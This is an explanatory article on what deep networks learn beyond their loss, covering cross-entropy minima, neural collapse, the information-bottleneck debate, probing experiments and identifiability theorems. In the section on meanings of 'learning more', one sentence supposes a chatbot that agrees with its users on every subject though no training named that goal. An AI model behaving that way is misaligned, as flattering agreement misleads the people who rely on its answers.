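# What deep networks learn beyond their training objective

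## What does a training objective fix, and what does it leave open?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the general form of the function, gather data, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the training objective or loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the data. They do not write down the rule that the network ends up following. Networks of this kind now classify images, predict the shapes of proteins and write text. Such a network has learned to produce outputs with a low loss, but researchers and philosophers disagree about whether that is a complete description of what it has learned.

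### Layers, readout and loss

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines the simplest kind of network as a chain of nested functions:

$$f(x) = f_n(f_{n-1}(\dots f_2(f_1(x))))$$

Each $f_i$ is a layer. It takes a list of numbers and returns another list, typically by multiplying the first list by a matrix of weights, adding constants and applying a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer is the output layer, the ones before it are hidden layers, and $n$ is the depth. The pattern of numbers (activations) that a hidden layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. Calling it a representation here does not imply that the pattern stands for anything.

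The last layer of a classifier is usually a linear map, called the readout. If $h(x)$ is the last hidden representation and $U$ is the readout matrix, then $Uh(x)$ lists one score per class. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the network's predicted probabilities $q(y|x)$. Large language models end the same way, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the classes and the text so far as the input.

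Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. Each step computes the loss on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a step is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size.

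For classification and for text the usual loss is cross-entropy. On a single example it is $-\log q(y|x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Labels are often uncertain even for someone who sees the input. Take a blurry digit that people read as a 7 eight times out of ten, and write $p(y|x)$ for the true probabilities. The expected loss on that input splits into two parts:

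$$-\sum_y p \log q \;=\; -\sum_y p\log p \;+\; \sum_y p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

The first part is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are and does not depend on the network's weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. So the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs the true conditional distribution.

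For the blurry digit, predicting 0.8 for "7" gives an expected loss of $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2$, or about 0.500 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Predicting 0.9 gives about 0.545, and predicting 0.7 gives about 0.526. Predicting 1 gives an infinite expected loss, even though "7" is the more likely reading.

This reasoning concerns the average loss over endlessly many draws from the source of the data, but a real training set is finite. If it contains the blurry digit only once, labelled 7, the loss on that set is lowest when the network gives 7 a probability of 1. Developers therefore also measure the loss on test data from the same source that they kept out of training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two regimes. In the interpolation regime, a network has reached the lowest possible training loss, and the open question is whether its test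 loss is low too. In the saturation regime, it has reached the lowest test loss as well. They argue that large language models belong in the saturation regime, and that questions remain even there.

The minimum of the next-token loss fixes more than a language model's next-word probabilities. The model's losses on the successive tokens of a text add up to the negative log probability it gives the whole text, so a model at the minimum has the right probabilities for entire documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising this loss also leads to models that tests with bounded computing power cannot distinguish statistically from the source of the text.

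### What the minimum leaves open

Inputs that never occur contribute nothing to the expected loss, whatever the network outputs on them. To show this, Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules define this language: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so no training string begins that way, and the loss doesn't constrain how the network continues it. The trained networks still made the numbers match for 43.7% of the rule-breaking prompts, averaged over 20 runs, compared with none before training.

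Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more versions with an extra term in the loss, one on helpful data and one on poisoned data. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the broken prompts differed widely, so low test loss alone cannot explain the 43.7%. They attribute this result to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit the same data equally well.

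Reizinger and colleagues have a second argument, which applies even if real text is so varied that hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For one idealised source of text, they prove that a distribution can be arbitrarily close to the source in KL divergence and still fail at in-context learning on sufficiently long prompts. The proof does not show that training ever produces such a distribution. Since actual language models do learn in context, something other than the loss value presumably steers training away from it.

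The loss also doesn't fix the inner representations. Multiplying the last representation $h(x)$ by any invertible matrix $M$, and the readout $U$ by its inverse, leaves the scores unchanged: $(UM^{-1})(Mh(x)) = Uh(x)$. If the hidden layer has more dimensions than the readout uses, one can also add to $h(x)$ any vector that $U$ maps to zero. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) includes such a term in its analysis of classifiers and notes that it may be nonlinear or arbitrary.

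Two networks can behave identically and still be very different inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied tiny networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel draws a picture that shows its output for every input it can receive. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an earlier project that evolved networks through open-ended search. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. They also plotted each hidden neuron's output as a picture, and these pictures differed radically between the two networks. The evolved network came close to having one mechanism for each regularity of the image, with different regularities kept separate. In the network trained by gradient descent, pieces of the same regularity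 were scattered over disconnected parts, and changing one feature also affected others.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same disorder, but a network that draws one picture is weak evidence about a language model. The experiment is strong evidence for the narrower point that networks can behave identically and still differ inside, because there are no untested inputs on which their behaviour could differ.

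Many solutions can satisfy a training objective, and which one training reaches depends on details outside the loss, such as the scale of the starting weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 2019 experiment in which a "student" network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. Two runs differ in a multiplier on the student's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three units. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. A lazy student imitates its teacher by recombining features that were roughly in place at its random start, so inspecting it would not reveal the teacher's structure.

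### Four things that "learning more" can mean

When people say that a network has learned more than its objective, they may mean that it keeps information the labels did not require. For example, a network trained to tell dogs from cats might have hidden layers that still separate terriers from spaniels. The claim is almost empty if it means only that the information is still present, because a layer that scrambles its input reversibly keeps all of it, with or without training. The claim is more substantial if the information is easier to extract from the trained network than from the raw input, or from an untrained network of the same design.

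A bolder claim is that the network recovers the causes behind the data. These causes are latent variables, quantities that helped generate the data but that the network does not receive, such as the position of the lamp in a photographed room. Fitting labels could be enough to recover them only if they are identifiable, meaning that the data and the objective determine them up to a specified transformation, such as a linear map.

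Others mean behaviour outside the training data. Every network returns some output for every input of the right format, so only a pattern in those outputs needs explaining, such as matching numbers of a's and b's after a prompt unlike any training string.

Finally, a network might acquire dispositions that nobody specified. For example, a chatbot might agree with its users on every subject even though no part of its training named agreement as a goal. Such a disposition can appear on ordinary inputs too, not just strange ones. It affects many tasks, and a description of any single task would leave it out.

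Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another. A hidden layer may separate terriers from spaniels even if the network's output never depends on the difference. A network may also follow a rule on new inputs using a computation unrelated to the process that generated the data.

### The deflationary view

A trained network can be described more plainly as only a function fitted to data. On this view, every output is arithmetic on the weights, and every weight results from steps that lowered the loss. Anything the network seems to learn beyond its objective comes from the data, the architecture and the initial weights, and talk of concepts or knowledge adds nothing to that account. For language models, the slogan is "just next-token prediction". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as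 a proponent. He calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what these models do, and finds it noteworthy that this is enough for reasoning problems they have not seen before.

This view has produced useful research. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) makes sense of language models' shortcomings by looking at the problem the models must solve, which it divides into training task, training distribution and architecture. It also finds the models more impressive when seen this way, since it is remarkable that a next-word predictor can handle rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, even if it makes mistakes.

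Grzankowski and colleagues raise two objections to the slogan that language models just predict the next token. The first is that functions change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started to optimise it as one, and developers likewise go on to train language models to answer questions and please users. This is right, but it shows only that a chatbot has had several objectives, not that it learned more than those objectives specify. The second objection is that "next-token prediction" cannot explain why, of two models that both predict tokens, one answers questions about baseball well and the other gives baking advice. A deflationist can reply that the training data differ. The objections therefore defeat the slogan about tokens but not the broader claim about fitted functions.

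That broader claim is harder to refute because, without the "only", it rules nothing out. A fitted function can keep information about breeds, mirror the causes of its data and follow rules outside its training data. The deflationary view conflicts with the four claims only if it holds that facts about a network's representations explain and predict nothing beyond what its loss, data and architecture already explain. Knowing what a hidden layer encodes, for example, would then not help anyone predict the network's outputs on new inputs or change them in a controlled way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. It recommends examining how trained models behave and what happens inside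 them.

Researchers use three tools for this. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations of an already trained network, whose weights stay frozen. An intervention is a change researchers make to the activations to see how it affects the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope these directions are easier to interpret individually than neurons are.

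### A black box with the lid off

These tools work because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity, not opacity. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that networks are fully transparent in this mathematical sense but still calls them opaque, because in general nobody can interpret the weights in terms of what the network models. Duede uses the philosopher Creel's distinction between levels of transparency. A network lacks algorithmic transparency if nobody can establish which high-level rules turn its inputs into outputs, and it lacks structural transparency if nobody can tell how the weights carry out those rules.

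Both are ways of not knowing how the computation runs. But the developers of a network that separates photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs might understand in detail how training shapes networks of that design and still be unable to say whether this one relies on the animals' muzzles or on the snow behind them. Is not knowing what a network learned from its data a separate sense in which it is a black box, distinct from not knowing its algorithm?

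## Do networks keep distinctions that their labels never asked for?

Researchers have found evidence that training can both erase and preserve distinctions that the labels do not require, sometimes in the same network. For example, distinguishing terriers from spaniels does not lower the loss of a network that only has to tell dogs from cats, so training might erase the difference. But the two breeds look different, and the loss does not penalise a layer for representing that, so the difference might also survive.

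### Neural collapse

The most striking evidence for erasure comes from classifiers that are trained further after they already label every training image correctly. Such a network still gives the right class a probability slightly below 1, so the cross-entropy loss stays above zero and gradient descent keeps changing the weights. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late period in three standard kinds of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets. They found that the last hidden representations of images with the same label converge almost to a single point, the class mean, and named this neural collapse. It is unrelated to "model collapse", a failure of generative models caused by feedback from their own output (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026).

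To measure the collapse, Papyan and colleagues compared the spread within classes to the spread between them. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of the last representation $h$ over the training images of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ its mean over all of them. The two spreads are

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}\,(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathrm{Ave}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

and the measure is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a stand-in for division that works even when a matrix has no inverse. If $h$ were a single number, this would be the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and then by $C$. The measure fell throughout training and kept falling long after the training error had reached zero.

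The class means also end up equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two for $C$ classes. With three classes, for example, the means form an equilateral triangle. The rows of the readout line up with the class means, and the network picks the class with the nearest mean. Cats are then no closer to dogs than to trucks, so complete collapse would erase the similarities between classes as well as the differences within them.

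Theorists have proved that collapse occurs in simplified models where an optimiser can freely move each training image's last-layer representation. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, point out that the images themselves have no effect in such a model, because its loss depends only on the labels. These proofs therefore can't show whether structure in the images survives in a real network.

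The measure captures the size of the remaining variation, not the information in it. Suppose $h$ is a single number, with terriers at 9.9 and spaniels at 10.1, and two breeds of cat at −9.9 and −10.1. The variance within classes is 0.01 and the variance between them is 100, so the measure is 0.00005. This looks like almost total collapse, but a threshold at 10 still separates terriers from spaniels without error.

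Researchers also disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it does not appear on test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance and transfer to new tasks. A study by Galanti and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that collapse does carry over to test images and to new classes. Papyan and colleagues had linked collapse to better generalization. In their results, test accuracy rose between the first epoch (pass through the training data) with zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points. All three declines were on the two datasets with the most classes.

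### The dispute over compression

An older argument for erasure concerns every hidden layer, and it measures information directly. The mutual information $I(X;T)$ between an input $X$ and a layer's activations $T$ is the number of bits by which knowing $T$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$. Likewise, $I(T;Y)$ is the information that the layer carries about the label $Y$. The information bottleneck, a theory of what makes a representation efficient, defines the best representations as those that minimise

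$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where the number $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input. An efficient representation in this sense drops whatever doesn't help to predict the label.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training finds such representations even though no term in the loss rewards them. Their networks were small, with layers of two to twelve neurons and tanh activation, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The 4,096 inputs were equally likely, so a layer could hold up to 12 bits about the input, while predicting the label required only about one. They trained 50 networks from different random starts and tracked $I(X;T)$ and $I(T;Y)$ in each layer. The layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs, then lost information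 about the input over the next several thousand.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Once the error is low, the steps are mostly noise, and the weights move at random among settings that fit the labels equally well. They believed that the resulting compression is largely why deep networks don't overfit. But when the networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, the second phase also removed information about the label.

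A layer without noise usually gives different activations for different inputs, even if the inputs differ only in the tenth decimal place. A layer that does this never loses any information about its input. To get a quantity that could change, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. "Compression" then meant that more inputs shared the same bins.

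Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replied that the second phase reflects this way of measuring together with the choice of activation function. If two inputs give a tanh neuron values of 0.2 and 0.3 before it applies the function, its outputs are about 0.20 and 0.29, which fall in different bins. If training then makes the incoming weights ten times larger, those values become 2 and 3, and the outputs are about 0.96 and 0.995. Both are now in the top bin, so the measured information has dropped. Saxe and colleagues found that functions that level off at both ends produce a compression phase in this way. Linear functions do not, and neither do functions that level off at only one end, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020)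 recounts that the ReLU version of the original network compressed only in its final layer, which still used an S-shaped function. Saxe and colleagues also got the original two-phase pattern when they computed each step from the whole training set, so the noise of small batches can't be the cause.

Later measurements don't support a general rule for either side. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks sometimes compress and sometimes don't, and that compression can come before fitting. It also found compression with several other activation functions that don't level off at both ends. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes work on networks with built-in noise, which compress because their hidden representations cluster together. In a larger classifier, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*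 (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that networks whose layers are invertible by design do not compress at all in the information-theoretic sense, so a network can evidently learn its labels without discarding the rest of its input.

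Saxe and colleagues did find that when only part of the input mattered for the task, hidden layers compressed information about the irrelevant part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards.

### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues tested the two expectations against each other by training a network on labels that did not match the visible structure of its images. They took CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and automobiles with frogs. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, to convergence using only the five merged labels.

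The network collapsed into five tight clusters, as predicted, according to the measures of Papyan and colleagues. But when Yang and colleagues computed the average squared distance between each pair of original classes, they found that dogs were closer to other dogs than to airplanes. Each of the five clusters contained two smaller ones, which corresponded to the original classes.

They then tested how much of the ten-class division they could recover without the original labels. For each merged class, they reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data that is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. They split the resulting points into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, which gave every training image one of ten reconstructed labels. Finally, they trained a linear probe on the full representations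 to predict these labels and tested it on new images against the true ten classes.

The probe was right on more than 93% of the test images, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the two classes in each pair had merged into a single point for both training and test images, no probe could have been right much more than half the time. Yang and colleagues did use a little outside knowledge. They told the algorithm to look for two groups in each merged class, then tried every way of matching groups to class names and reported the best result. Neither step could create a division that was absent from the representations. The final test also matters because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between clusters, so a t-SNE picture alone would be weak evidence.

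Early in training, the representations gather into ten clusters that follow the original classes. They contract into five clusters that follow the training labels only after the network has reached perfect training accuracy. The ten-class structure therefore develops during training and isn't just left over from the random starting weights.

The same order appeared when Yang and colleagues used more labels than the images have distinct classes. They split each of the ten original classes at random into two, which gave 20 labels. The network again formed ten clusters first and later moved towards 20. At the end, the two halves of each original class were still closer together than other pairs, though less so than earlier in training. The labels therefore shape the final representation even when they correspond to nothing visible.

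When Yang and colleagues continued the five-label run for 1,000 epochs, the two classes within a merged class still formed separate clusters. These clusters might collapse completely if training continued indefinitely, but the result shows that this limit is a poor description of the networks people actually train.

### When the distinction fades

The result depends partly on merging classes as unrelated as airplanes and dogs. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, whose makers grouped its 100 classes into 20 natural superclasses of five. With the superclasses as labels, the network separated only some of the classes inside them. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters, while the other invertebrates in their group were more distinct. When the researchers instead merged the 100 classes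 into 20 groups at random, the network separated the original classes much better. The evidence for this contrast is a set of t-SNE plots, which don't measure how accurately a probe could recover each class.

A likely explanation is that no single feature identifies a class containing both airplanes and dogs. The network has to detect each of them and map both to the same output, so it learns features that distinguish them as a by-product of getting the label right. For a class of bicycles and motorcycles, shared features such as two wheels and handlebars can be enough.

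The clusters inside merged classes appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and some learning rates and weight-decay settings gave stronger structure than others (weight decay pulls the weights towards zero). Yang and colleagues examined further factors in small two-layer networks, using artificial data drawn from eight clusters, with two clusters to each label. They compared the average squared distance between two clusters with the same label to the average squared distance within a cluster. A ratio near 1 would mean the network had kept no distinction. The ratio grew with the number of input dimensions and hidden neurons, but weight decay did not affect it. Clusters that began too close together did not separate. For a related idealised case, they prove that gradient descent keeps two clusters with the same label apart. These results concern classifiers of modest size and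 don't establish that a large language model retains unlabelled distinctions to the same degree.

### Distinctions on the way to the label

Nearly a decade earlier, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) had described a clear case of a network that needed distinctions nobody had labelled. The network had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, but none of its labels named an object. For each hidden unit, Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 image regions that activated it most and asked crowd workers what the regions had in common and which ones didn't fit. Many of the 256 units in one late layer responded to particular objects. Fifteen detected buildings, and six each detected a different type of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues say that these may reflect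 incomplete learning or a representation based on textures and parts.

Across object classes, the number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated photographs (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also deleted regions from photographs, always choosing the one that mattered least to the network's score, until the network got the scene wrong. In 87% of bedroom photographs, the last version that the network classified correctly still contained the bed. Beds had no label of their own, but detecting them reduced the loss because they help to identify bedrooms.

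Networks can also preserve similarities between classes, which can show up in their output. In an example from *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018), a classifier given an image of a dog might assign a probability of 0.9 to "dog", 0.1 to "cat", one in a million to "cow" and one in a billion to "car". The wrong-answer probabilities show that dogs resemble cats far more than cars, which can't be learned from the label "dog" alone.

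*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) measured how much this extra information helps a second network. A speech-recognition model trained on the full dataset correctly classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of sound). The same model trained on only 3% of the data reached 44.5% before it began to overfit. When it was trained on that same 3% to match the output probabilities of a model trained on the full dataset, it reached 57.0%.

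This result is only partly a case of learning more than the objective specifies. As with the blurry digit, the loss itself favours giving some probability to the alternatives when a sound is ambiguous. The network can learn those probabilities from the labels of many similar examples, though no single label contains them. The experiment also doesn't contradict neural collapse, which would give all the wrong classes equal scores. The full-data speech model classified only 63.4% of its training frames correctly, so it was far from the late phase of training in which collapse occurs.

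### Which unneeded features training suppresses

Colour, shape and texture tend to go together in photographs, which makes it hard to say which features a label requires. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, therefore generated images that varied each feature independently. Every image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to classify one of these features while the other two were irrelevant, then used linear probes to see what the upper layers encoded.

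Even before training, a probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image in small patches), and shape and texture well above chance. Training made the target feature easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. It made the irrelevant features harder to read than in the untrained network, but the probe could still read them better than chance.

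A network can encode a feature poorly even when that feature predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on data in which shape and colour were perfectly correlated, so either was enough to predict the label. The network encoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well, and in some layers shape was harder for a probe to read than before training. When shape and texture were correlated instead, the network encoded shape better than texture. In both cases, the better-encoded feature was the one that a probe could read more easily from the untrained network.

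They also trained a network on data where it could predict the label from either an easy feature or a more reliable hard one. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half, while extracting the hard feature from the second half required combining digits nonlinearly. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature agreed with it 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easy one.

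The probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it had no connection to the label, so finding it did not show that the network used it. They could read the hard feature reliably only when other tests showed that the network relied on it. Even when the individual input digits were irrelevant, the probes could read them about 80% of the time, but not their nonlinear combination. This suggests that simple features can persist from the input without being used, while a feature that takes several steps to compute appears only if it is useful for the training task.

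The same preference could affect the network that separates wolves from dogs. If snow is easier to detect than muzzle shape, the network may rely on snow even where muzzles are the more reliable clue. A probe for muzzle shape might then detect little in the upper layers, although every training photograph showed a muzzle. Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing the untrained network as a way to predict, with little compute, which features it might come to use.

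## Why would fitting labels recover the causes behind the data?

The scene classifier learned to detect beds because beds are a good clue to bedrooms. Several theorems make this idea precise by giving conditions under which a classifier can reach the lowest possible loss only by recovering latent variables behind its data, up to a linear map. They also show which latent variables the classifier can discard.

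### Identifiability

If you know only that two numbers add up to 7, you can't identify either one, because 3 and 4 fit as well as 1 and 6.

Inputs alone usually don't identify the latent variables behind them. Suppose two latent variables are spread evenly over a disc, and a fixed function turns each point of the disc into an image. Twist the disc by rotating each ring around the centre by an angle that depends on its radius. The twisted points are still spread evenly, and a second function that undoes the twist and then applies the first function produces the same images from them. We therefore couldn't tell from any number of images which pair of latent variables is the real one. Labels can help because their probabilities may depend on the latent variables in a way that the twist would change.

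### The linear theorem

Zhou and Klindt consider a vector $z$ of latent variables and a fixed function $g$ that turns it into an input $x = g(z)$, such as an image. The label probabilities are

$$p(y|z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^*z)$$

where the matrix $W^*$ has one row per class. The network turns $x$ into a last hidden representation with $m$ dimensions, written $h(z)$ because $z$ determines $x$, and predicts $q(y|z) = \mathrm{softmax}(Uh(z))$.

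Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Subtracting the average row of $W^*$ from each of its rows therefore changes no probability, and the same is true for $U$. After this centring, the rank $n'$ of $W^*$ is the number of independent directions in latent space that affect the label.

The theorem covers networks with $m \ge n'$. Every global minimum of the loss then has the form

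$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*, \qquad U\nu(z) = 0$$

The part $Az$ is a linear map of the latent variables. The part $\nu(z)$ does not affect the readout's output, so it can be any function of $z$.

The proof is short. Because $W^*$ has rank $n' \le m$, it can be split into a product $U_0A_0$ that passes through $m$ dimensions. A flexible enough network can undo $g$ and output $A_0z$, so perfect predictions are possible, and every global minimum must have $q = p$. Now take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two classes, $y$ and $y'$. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

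$$(u_y - u_{y'})\cdot h(z) = (w^*_y - w^*_{y'})\cdot z$$

where $u_y$ and $w^*_y$ are rows of $U$ and $W^*$. The right side is linear in $z$. The left side involves only the part of $h(z)$ that can change the predicted probabilities, so this part must be linear in $z$ as well. Whatever is left over is $\nu(z)$.

The rank after centring is at most the number of classes minus one. For a network that distinguishes dogs from cats, the theorem therefore guarantees recovery of at most one linear combination of latent variables. For the scene classifier, which has 205 labels, it could guarantee recovery of up to 204.

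### An example with three latent variables

Take three classes, three latent variables and three hidden dimensions, with

$$U = W^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows already add up to zero, and the rank is 2. Consider three networks with the representations $(z_1, z_2, 0)$, $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ and $(z_1, z_2, \sin z_1)$. The readout multiplies the third coordinate by zero, so all three networks produce the scores $z_1$, $z_2$ and $-z_1-z_2$ on every input and therefore have the same loss. For example, when $z = (1, 0, 5)$, the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the predicted probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

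With this readout, the loss fixes the first two coordinates. If training can also change $U$, a network could store $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$, and a different readout could recover $z_1$ and $z_2$. But a two-dimensional layer that stored $z_1^3$ and $z_2$ would have a higher loss, because no linear readout can turn $z_1^3$ back into $z_1$. The loss does not constrain $z_3$. The first network discards it, the second keeps it, and the third uses the space to store a nonlinear function of something it already stores.

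### What the theorem assumes

The function $g$ must be continuous and invertible, so each image must determine all its latent variables. An image doesn't do this when one object completely hides another. The loss must also be the average over infinitely many samples, and training must reach its global minimum. Real training uses finite data and may not reach that minimum.

The assumption about the form of the labels is the most important. Zhou and Klindt describe two ways it could hold. In the first, the label comes before the latent variables, as when a person decides on a digit and then draws it. If the latent variables follow exponential distributions whose rates depend on the digit, the softmax form follows from Bayes' rule, provided that all digits are equally common and their distributions have equal entropy. In the second, the latent variables come first, as when an annotator labels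 a photograph, and the softmax form is an assumption. Ordinary labels can violate that assumption. If airplanes and dogs each fit the form, a class that merges them generally doesn't, because its probability is proportional to a sum of two exponentials and its log odds are no longer linear in $z$.

This assumption also determines what the network recovers linearly. If the log odds of a label depended on the cube of a lamp's position, the theorem would apply with the cube as the latent variable, and the network would represent the cube linearly rather than the position.

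A defender of the deflationary view can accept all of this. The visible part of $h$ carries the same information as the log odds of the labels, and minimizing the loss determines those log odds whatever the causes are. The theorem recovers the causes from the log odds by assuming a linear relationship between them. Whether natural images approximately satisfy that assumption is an empirical question.

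### Simulations and benchmarks

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves an earlier theorem for latent variables that lie on a sphere. Each class $c$ has a central direction $v_c$, and its latent vectors cluster around it with density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c\cdot z}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives $p(c|z) = \mathrm{softmax}(\kappa v_c\cdot z)$, again a softmax. The theorem also requires enough classes, with varied enough directions, for every latent dimension to affect the label. If $h$ has as many dimensions as $z$, it is then linear in $z$, with no invisible part.

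Reizinger and colleagues first proved a version of this result for a training method that gives every image its own label. They concluded that almost any classification task would recover the causes behind the data. But the result requires varied classes, and a two-class task can never meet that requirement if there are two or more latent dimensions.

To test the theorem, the researchers generated latent vectors, passed them through an invertible network to produce data, and trained a second network to predict the class. They then fitted a linear map from the second network's representations to the true latent vectors and measured $R^2$, the share of variance explained, on held-out data. $R^2$ was 99.8% with 5 latent dimensions, 100 classes and $\kappa = 10$. It fell to 97.2% with 10 dimensions and 82.1% with 20. With 5 dimensions but only 10 classes, it was 97.5%. Replacing the assumed distribution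 with a normal one still gave 99.6%, but a Laplace distribution gave 85.4%.

The worst result, 65.5%, came from very tight clusters ($\kappa = 50$), although this setting satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A likely reason is that tight clusters make the labels almost certain. Differences between examples of the same class then barely affect the loss, so a finite training run does little to make the network represent them accurately.

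Reizinger and colleagues also used DisLib, a collection of image datasets with known latent variables, such as the size and position of an object. They trained a plain three-layer network and a ResNet-18 to predict only the object's category, then used linear models to predict the other latent variables from each network's representations. The table gives correlations between predicted and true values.

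| Dataset and latent variable | Raw pixels | Three-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, scale | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D, horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| MPI 3D real, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB, elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

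All of these variables were easier to read from either network than from the pixels. Raw pixels are a weak baseline, though, and an untrained network would be a stricter one.

The theorem doesn't explain most of these results either. The latent variables in such benchmarks vary independently, so an object's shape gives no information about its position. Position therefore has no effect on the label probabilities, just like $z_3$ in the example, and a network could discard it without raising its loss. Position is still readable, which is evidence that networks keep more information than they need to minimize the loss.

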